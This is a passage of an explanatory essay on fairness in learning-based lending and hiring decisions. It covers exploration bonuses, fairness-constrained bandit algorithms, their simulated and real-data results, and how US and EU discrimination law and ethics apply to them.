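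SELLF, the method in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, uses an upper bound on this error. It estimates the prediction error for refused people from the errors for accepted people, giving more weight to those who resemble the refused. It then adds a margin that shrinks as outcomes accumulate and grows as accepted and refused people become less alike. To keep the true gap below a limit of 0.05, both the measured gap and the possible error in it must stay below 0.025. For a group that the bank refuses 60% of the time, the predictions could then be off by at most about 4 points, even if those for the other group were perfect. The bank can meet this condition by predicting better or by refusing fewer people.

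The bound is pessimistic because it allows for the worst unfairness consistent with the data. SELLF also adds no bonus to applicants' scores. It trains its policy by reinforcement learning, with penalties for a large measured gap and for accepting people who differ too much from those it refuses. The paper tests SELLF in three simulations that combine real data with invented rules for how people change over time.

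| Simulation | What should be equal | Gap without fairness penalties | Gap with SELLF | Final units without penalties | Final units with SELLF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending | Acceptance of good borrowers | 0.38 | 0.03 | 1,625 | 1,246 |
| Bail | Accuracy of decisions | 0.09 | 0.05 | 999 | 991 |
| School admission | Share who would pass an exam | 0.15 | 0.12 | 1,220 | 1,132 |

In lending, SELLF nearly closed the gap but reduced the lender's gain from 625 units to 246. The bail result is weak evidence about whether defendants were better off. The penalty for releasing someone who reoffends was so large in this simulation that no method made a gain, and one comparison method finished with exactly 1,000 units, the same as if it had released nobody. In school admission, no method reduced the gap to 0.05. Even a method given the hidden outcomes only reduced it to 0.12, because students'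 chances of passing depended heavily on where they started.

### Similar chances for similar people

A lender can check some fairness requirements without knowing any outcomes. *Optimal Learning in Fairness-Aware Contextual Bandits* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) requires that any two applicants' chances of acceptance differ by at most a constant L times the distance between their features. The lender then can't accept everyone just above a cutoff and refuse everyone just below it. As with fairness in hindsight, someone has to decide which features make two people similar, including whether postcodes should count.

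Suppose applicants' scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and their repayment rate rises steadily with score from 50% to 90%. The bank from the earlier examples breaks even at a 70% repayment rate, or a score of 0.5. If L is 2, its best fair policy raises the chance of a loan steadily from 0% at a score of 0.25 to 100% at 0.75. Someone with a 66% chance of repaying gets a loan 30% of the time, and someone with a 74% chance gets one 70% of the time. This policy costs the bank about 8% of its profit. If L is 4, the chance of a loan rises twice as fast and the cost is about 2%. Xue and colleagues prove that the cost shrinks in proportion to 1/L² once L is large.

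The bank bears this cost even after it knows every repayment rate, because the lottery continues. But the lottery also lets the bank observe outcomes for people below the cutoff. Xue and colleagues show that when features vary continuously, a greedy rule can therefore learn without a bonus after a short random phase. If features take only a few values, there may be no applicants in the range where the policy is random. For this case they propose a UCB rule that considers all the reward weights consistent with the data and picks the combination of weights and fair policy that would have earned the most on past applicants. The optimism applies only to the rewards, and the limit on differences in treatment holds exactly in every round.

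Regret, measured against the best policy under the same limit, is of order √T for T applicants with up to three features and T^((d−2)/(d−1)) with d ≥ 4 features, ignoring logarithmic factors. For 10,000 applicants, these formulas give about 100 with three features, 460 with four and 3,600 with ten. Regret grows this fast because the best way to phase in acceptance depends on how many applicants lie on each side of the cutoff, and with many features the cutoff is a large surface. The bank would have to learn this even if it already knew everyone's repayment rate. Xue and colleagues prove that, for one common measure of distance, no algorithm can achieve regret of a lower order.

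The tests on real data cover only the greedy version. Relaxing L from 0.25 to 4 raised its accuracy from 74.3% to 76.8% at predicting who earns more than $50,000 in the Adult census records, and from 54.0% to 57.5% at predicting who has a job in a second dataset. About three quarters of the people in Adult earn less than $50,000, so predicting a low income for everyone would do about as well. The tests therefore give little evidence of how much accuracy a lender with a good model would lose by meeting the requirement.

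### Two requirements that no lender could meet together

Suppose that each month a bank has one applicant from each of two groups and can make one loan. Everyone within a group looks the same to the bank, and the groups differ enough that fairness in hindsight never requires comparing members of one with members of the other. The bank also guarantees each group 10% of the loans.

No sequence of loans can satisfy both fairness in hindsight and the guarantee. If the first loan goes to group A, fairness in hindsight requires that every later applicant from A also get a loan, so group B never gets one. But the guarantee requires a loan to B by the tenth month. The same conflict arises if the first loan goes to B.

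Tossing a coin every month would come close to satisfying fairness in hindsight. If the requirement applied to chances instead of loans, giving everyone a 50% chance would satisfy it, and the first ten loans would all go to one group only about once in 500 tries. But the bank would have to keep tossing the coin even if it learned that group A repays far more often, because it couldn't raise A's chance without lowering B's.

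## Law and ethics of favouring uncertain applicants

A lender can choose which of these fairness requirements to adopt, but it has to obey discrimination law. Whether an exploration bonus is legal depends largely on whether it is a form of affirmative action. Lee and colleagues hold that it isn't, because affirmative action favours minority groups, while the bonus goes to anyone whose prediction is uncertain.

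### Does the bonus favour a group?

Favouring applicants for their uncertainty is clearly distinct from favouring a group only if group membership plays no part in calculating the uncertainty. If race is one of the model's features, two applicants who differ only in race can get different bonuses. A bank can check for this by changing only the race on an application. If the decision changes, the bank is favouring some people for their race, even if it calls the rule a bonus for uncertainty.

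A model that doesn't use race as a feature always passes this check, but the average bonus can still differ between groups. Suppose 30% of minority applicants and 5% of majority applicants have borrowed mainly from lenders that don't report to credit bureaus. If these applicants get a bonus of 0.10 and everyone else gets 0.01, the average bonus is about 0.037 for the minority and 0.015 for the majority. Within each group, though, only applicants with this kind of borrowing history get the larger bonus. A quota instead counts group membership and ignores uncertainty.

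Lee and colleagues' defence therefore suits a rule without group labels much better than one with them. Their own description allows either, because they want exploration to account for "differences in group-level uncertainty", which a bank can measure directly only if it knows each applicant's group. The choice can matter a lot. In the hiring test at a Fortune 500 company, removing race, ethnicity and gender from the UCB rule cut Black and Hispanic applicants' share of interviews from 24% to 14%.

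### US credit law

In the earlier lending example, applicants B and C both have a 68% predicted chance of repayment, just below the bank's 70% threshold. The bank accepts B, whose prediction could be off by 10 percentage points, and refuses C, whose prediction could be off by only 1. The legal question is whether C can sue the bank for this.

US law recognises two kinds of discrimination. *Disparate treatment* means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic, such as race or sex. *Disparate impact* means using a neutral-looking practice that disadvantages one group without sufficient justification. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate by race, sex, age and several other characteristics, and Regulation B contains the detailed rules. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which is responsible for these rules, changed them substantially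 in April 2026.

If B's race increased B's bonus, C has a strong claim of disparate treatment. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) allows a credit-scoring system to use age, but no other protected characteristic, and prohibits counting age against an elderly applicant. A bank that has lent to many older people might break that condition by giving older applicants smaller bonuses than younger ones, though the rule doesn't discuss such a case.

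If the model doesn't use race, the bank's intentions matter. The new rule allows neutral criteria unless they "function as proxies for protected characteristics" and the lender designed or applied them to help or harm people because of those characteristics. A bank that explores to find good borrowers should be safe, but not if it selects features because their bonuses go mostly to one racial group. Lee and colleagues justify the bonus partly as a remedy for past exclusion. If the bank gives that reason in its internal documents, C could cite it as evidence that the bank intended to favour a group.

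C could also claim disparate impact. In the example with unreported borrowing, the bank accepts 30% of minority applicants with a prediction of 68%, but only 5% of majority applicants with the same prediction. Under Regulation B's former "effects test", which NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026) quotes, such a difference could have been unlawful unless the bank showed a legitimate business need that less unequal methods couldn't meet as well. Learning who repays is a plausible need, but C could answer that random exploration would also meet it. Lee and colleagues' main simulation would support C, because random exploration worked about as well as using the intervals.

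The new rule, in force since 21 July 2026, removes the effects test and states that the Act does not provide for one. The CFPB argues that the Act, unlike the employment and housing statutes, has no wording about the effects of a practice. NCLC, a consumer law organisation, replies that Congress modelled the Act on an employment case that recognised disparate impact, and that regulators and courts accepted the test for 50 years. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the Act provides for the test.

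The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations sued to overturn the rule in May 2026. They didn't ask the court to suspend it in the meantime, and according to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), the court's schedule for written arguments runs until 12 January 2027. For now, C has little prospect of an impact claim under Regulation B. But a court could still read the Act differently from the CFPB, and impact claims remain available under the Fair Housing Act and some state laws. The same exploration bonus could therefore be legally safer for a car loan than for a mortgage.

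The rule also bars most explicit quotas in lending. Banks could previously reserve loans for a racial group through a *special purpose credit programme*, an exemption for lending that meets special social needs. For-profit lenders may no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who is eligible. However, the CFPB's commentary still gives the example of a product for people who fail the usual standards because of credit inexperience, or because their lenders don't report to credit bureaus. This is close to an exploration programme for people like B. It suggests that the agency accepts a thin record as a reason to lend differently, though it doesn't endorse UCB rules. The lender's written plan must also say when the programme will end or be reviewed for continued need, which suits a policy meant to collect data.

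### US employment law

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids both disparate treatment and disparate impact in employment. The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact under Title VII in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* in 1971. In April 2025 a presidential order set a policy of eliminating disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". The order affects which cases federal agencies pursue, but it can't repeal a statute, and rejected applicants can still sue.

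Title VII also restricts the use of race as a feature. A 1991 amendment forbids employers from adjusting the scores of employment-related tests, or using different cutoffs, on the basis of race or sex. A bonus that depends on an applicant's race looks very much like such an adjustment. An employer might argue that a score for screening applications isn't a "test", but would still have to explain why changing an applicant's race would change the decision.

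Li and colleagues say an advantage of their UCB rule is that it increases diversity without reserving interviews by race or gender, a practice that often faces legal challenges. This is a good argument for the version without group labels. The full version doesn't reserve interviews either, but it uses race in scoring each person, so it could also face a legal challenge.

Removing the labels doesn't rule out a claim of disparate impact. Under the usual US guideline, a group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. In the hiring test, the lowest rate was about 60% of the highest for the recruiters, 23% for the supervised model, 40% for the full UCB rule and 73% for UCB without labels. All four fall short of the guideline. The least favoured group was Black and Hispanic applicants under the recruiters and the supervised model, Asian applicants under the full UCB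 rule and White applicants under UCB without labels.

An employer that misses the guideline can still defend its practice as job-related and necessary for the business. Even then, the applicant can win by pointing to a less unequal alternative that the employer refuses to adopt. A Black applicant rejected by a greedy screening tool might propose UCB without labels as that alternative and cite the hiring test as evidence that it works. Disparate impact law could therefore push an employer towards optimism as well as away from it.

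| Design | What raises an applicant's chances | US credit law | US employment law |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCB with group labels | Little data, including on the applicant's race or sex | Unlawful | Probably unlawful |
| UCB without group labels | Little data on the applicant's other features | Lawful under Regulation B unless the lender intends to favour a group; impact claims possible under other laws | Lawful unless the employer intends to favour a group or can't justify unequal results |
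| Quota by race or sex | Group membership | Unlawful for for-profit lenders | Open to frequent legal challenges |

The credit law entries for group labels and quotas follow directly from the text of Regulation B. The other entries apply general principles to a new kind of rule. Lee and colleagues note that there is limited research on the legal implications of learning systems that explore, and they call for more.

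### Giving C a reason

When a US lender refuses an application, it has to tell the applicant the principal reasons or explain how to get them. The 2026 changes did not affect this duty. In May 2025 the CFPB withdrew its guidance on giving reasons for decisions made by complex algorithms (listed in *Withdrawn Guidance*), but the regulation still applies to those decisions.

According to the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons a lender gives must describe the factors it actually scored, and it may not leave out a principal one. America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* explains that saying the applicant's score was too low isn't enough. What the bank tells C must meet these requirements.

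One method the CFPB accepts is to compare C with applicants who just passed and find the factors on which C falls furthest behind. Suppose those applicants have an average prediction of 0.67 and an average bonus of 0.04. C's prediction of 0.68 is slightly better than theirs, but C's bonus of 0.01 is 0.03 lower. By this method, the main reason for the refusal is C's small bonus, which is small because the bank already has a lot of data on people like C.

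The notice might then say "number of similar past borrowers". Lenders don't have to explain how a factor hurt the applicant, so this could be enough, but C would probably assume that the number was too low. The bank could instead name C's income and debts, which it used to calculate both the prediction and the bonus. These reasons would be more familiar but less informative, since C's finances look no worse to the bank than B's. The commentary doesn't discuss exploration, so it is unclear which answer a court would require.

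The problem is different if the bank draws lots among applicants near the threshold and B loses. The commentary covers a similar case, in which a score falls into a "gray band" and a loan officer then decides. The lender must then give reasons from both stages. By analogy, the bank should tell B about both the draw and the score that led to it.

Giving accurate reasons also requires better records. US fair-lending law has traditionally focused on a model's inputs, but Lee and colleagues consider this less informative when a system keeps learning. Under UCB, the same application can succeed in March and fail in June because the bank has seen more outcomes. To reconstruct why it refused C, the bank needs a copy of the model and its data as they stood that day. If the bank draws lots, it also needs a record of the draw.

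### European law

EU law makes a similar distinction between *direct* and *indirect* discrimination. Under the Racial Equality Directive of 2000, which covers jobs and services such as loans, direct discrimination means treating someone worse than another person in a comparable situation because of racial or ethnic origin. Indirect discrimination means applying a neutral rule that puts people of some origin at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. Other directives cover characteristics such as sex, age and disability, in some cases only in employment.

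C would therefore need what Lee and colleagues call a "legitimate comparator". B seems the obvious choice, because B and C have the same predicted chance of repayment. The bank could reply that their situations aren't comparable, since it knows much less about people like B. Even if a court rejected this reply, C would have to connect the difference in treatment to a protected characteristic.

Losing a draw that ignores ethnicity isn't discrimination on grounds of ethnicity, although Lee and colleagues warn that random exploration might violate European law because it can give similar people different outcomes. The more practical risk is that a bank whose draw was fair could still lose a case because it can't show how it conducted the draw. Once a claimant has established facts that suggest discrimination, the directive requires the other side to prove that there was none.

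The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, which include hiring tools and credit scoring (Secure Privacy, *EU AI Act Digital Omnibus*, 2026). These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus came into force days earlier and postponed them to 2 December 2027 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026).

One of the postponed duties requires developers of systems that keep learning while in use to reduce the risk that biased outputs become the data for later decisions. A greedy lender that retrains only on the people it accepted has this problem, which exploration is meant to solve. Its developer might present an exploration bonus as the remedy, but no regulator can have enforced the duty yet, so nobody knows whether a bonus would satisfy it.

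The amendments also widen the legal basis for processing some personal data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). This could help a bank check which groups get the bonuses when its scores leave out ethnicity, but it doesn't allow the bank to add ethnicity to the scores.

### Treating similar people alike

Even if C has no legal claim, C can argue that the decision is unfair because a bank should treat similar people alike, and B and C are similar in the way that matters. Few people would dispute the first premise, so the disagreement is about whether B and C are similar in that way.

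B and C are equally likely to repay, and the only difference is that the bank would learn more from lending to B. That is a reason to choose B, but it doesn't make B more deserving, and the bank should tell C so.

The same objection arises between people who apply at different times. Suppose people like B keep repaying at exactly 68%. The prediction stays the same, but the bonus shrinks, and after about 2,000 more loans the upper end of the interval falls below 70%. The bank then refuses the next applicant, who has the same prediction as B and is just as likely to repay. This applicant can fairly say that the only change is that the bank has less to learn from lending to people like them.

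One reply is that the alternatives are worse. If the first loan obliged the bank to lend to everyone like B forever, it would lose an average of 0.20 on each loan, so it might never make the first one. The greedy rule doesn't guarantee equal treatment over time either, because its predictions also change with new data. Still, a greedy bank can tell a later applicant that the prediction got worse. An optimistic bank could make up for this by announcing beforehand how many exploratory loans it will make, or when it will stop. People would then know that B's loan was part of a limited programme and didn't commit the bank to lending to others like B.

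### Using people as sources of data

Another objection is that exploration uses people to produce data without their consent. Merely learning from what happens to people can't be wrong, since the greedy rule does that too. Exploration differs because the bank chooses B partly to get the data.

In lending, B has asked for the loan, would otherwise have been refused and can turn the offer down. B consents to the loan by accepting it, but can hardly give informed consent to the experiment without knowing that the bank expects to lose money. Since a default can leave a borrower worse off than a refusal, the bank should tell B its estimate and how uncertain it is. But if cautious people then decline, the bank will learn only about the less cautious ones and will misjudge the rest from its data.

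C and anyone else who loses a place to B haven't consented either, but the bank isn't using them as sources of data. Their complaint is that the bank preferred B, and B's consent doesn't answer it.

The objection is much stronger when exploration is a burden. A patient can refuse a less proven drug, but a taxpayer can't refuse an audit, so the agency has to justify exploratory audits without relying on consent. It could argue that everyone benefits from a tax system that works and that everyone runs a similar risk of being audited. This argument suits random audits much better than a UCB rule, which makes people with unusual returns more likely to be audited than others.

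### The harm of not exploring

The main counterargument is that refusing to explore isn't neutral, because lenders keep rejecting good borrowers from an underrated group. Lee and colleagues therefore want lenders to keep challenging their current cutoff.

This argument is convincing about the status quo, but it relies on two further premises. The first is that the group may be underrated. For people like B, there is about a 35% chance that the true repayment rate is above the threshold. If it isn't, the bank's exploration will lead it to make loans it would have been right to refuse, leaving some borrowers worse off.

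The second is that enough people will apply later to benefit. Lee and colleagues list three situations in which exploration raises particular legal concerns: few decisions in a short period, decisions with a high impact, and settings where fairness to each individual is crucial. An employer that hires three people a year might pass over strong candidates for a decade before it learns anything useful, and by then the job may have changed. A large bank can learn within a few years and use the result for thousands of applicants.

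The case for exploring also depends on who bears the loss. It is strong when loans aren't limited, because only the bank bears the expected loss on B. But if there is only one loan and B gets it instead of a better applicant, that applicant is denied a loan for the benefit of strangers. The bank is then avoiding one harm by imposing another, and it needs a better reason for this than that the greedy rule is also imperfect.

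### Objections to lotteries

Several of Lee and colleagues' concerns are about randomness and don't apply to UCB. For example, they worry that exploration may lead a lender to refuse someone whom the model expects to repay. This can happen in a lottery among all applicants, but not under an upper-bound rule with a fixed threshold, because the bonus only raises scores. When places are limited, UCB can still turn away a stronger applicant, but because it favours uncertainty, not by chance. UCB also gives two people with identical applications the same score on the same day, although ties still have to be broken.

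Customers may dislike lotteries too. Lee and colleagues cite research in which people judged random procedures partly by how familiar the procedures were. A public draw among borderline applicants might therefore be more acceptable than the hidden draws of Thompson sampling, even if both give an applicant the same chance.

But a lottery has an advantage over UCB. If the bank has money for one exploratory loan and draws lots between B and C, each has a 50% chance, and C can no longer complain that the bank preferred B because it was less certain about B. However, half of these loans would go to people like C, and the bank would learn almost nothing from them. For each loan it could learn from, it would have to make two on average, and lose 0.40 instead of 0.20.
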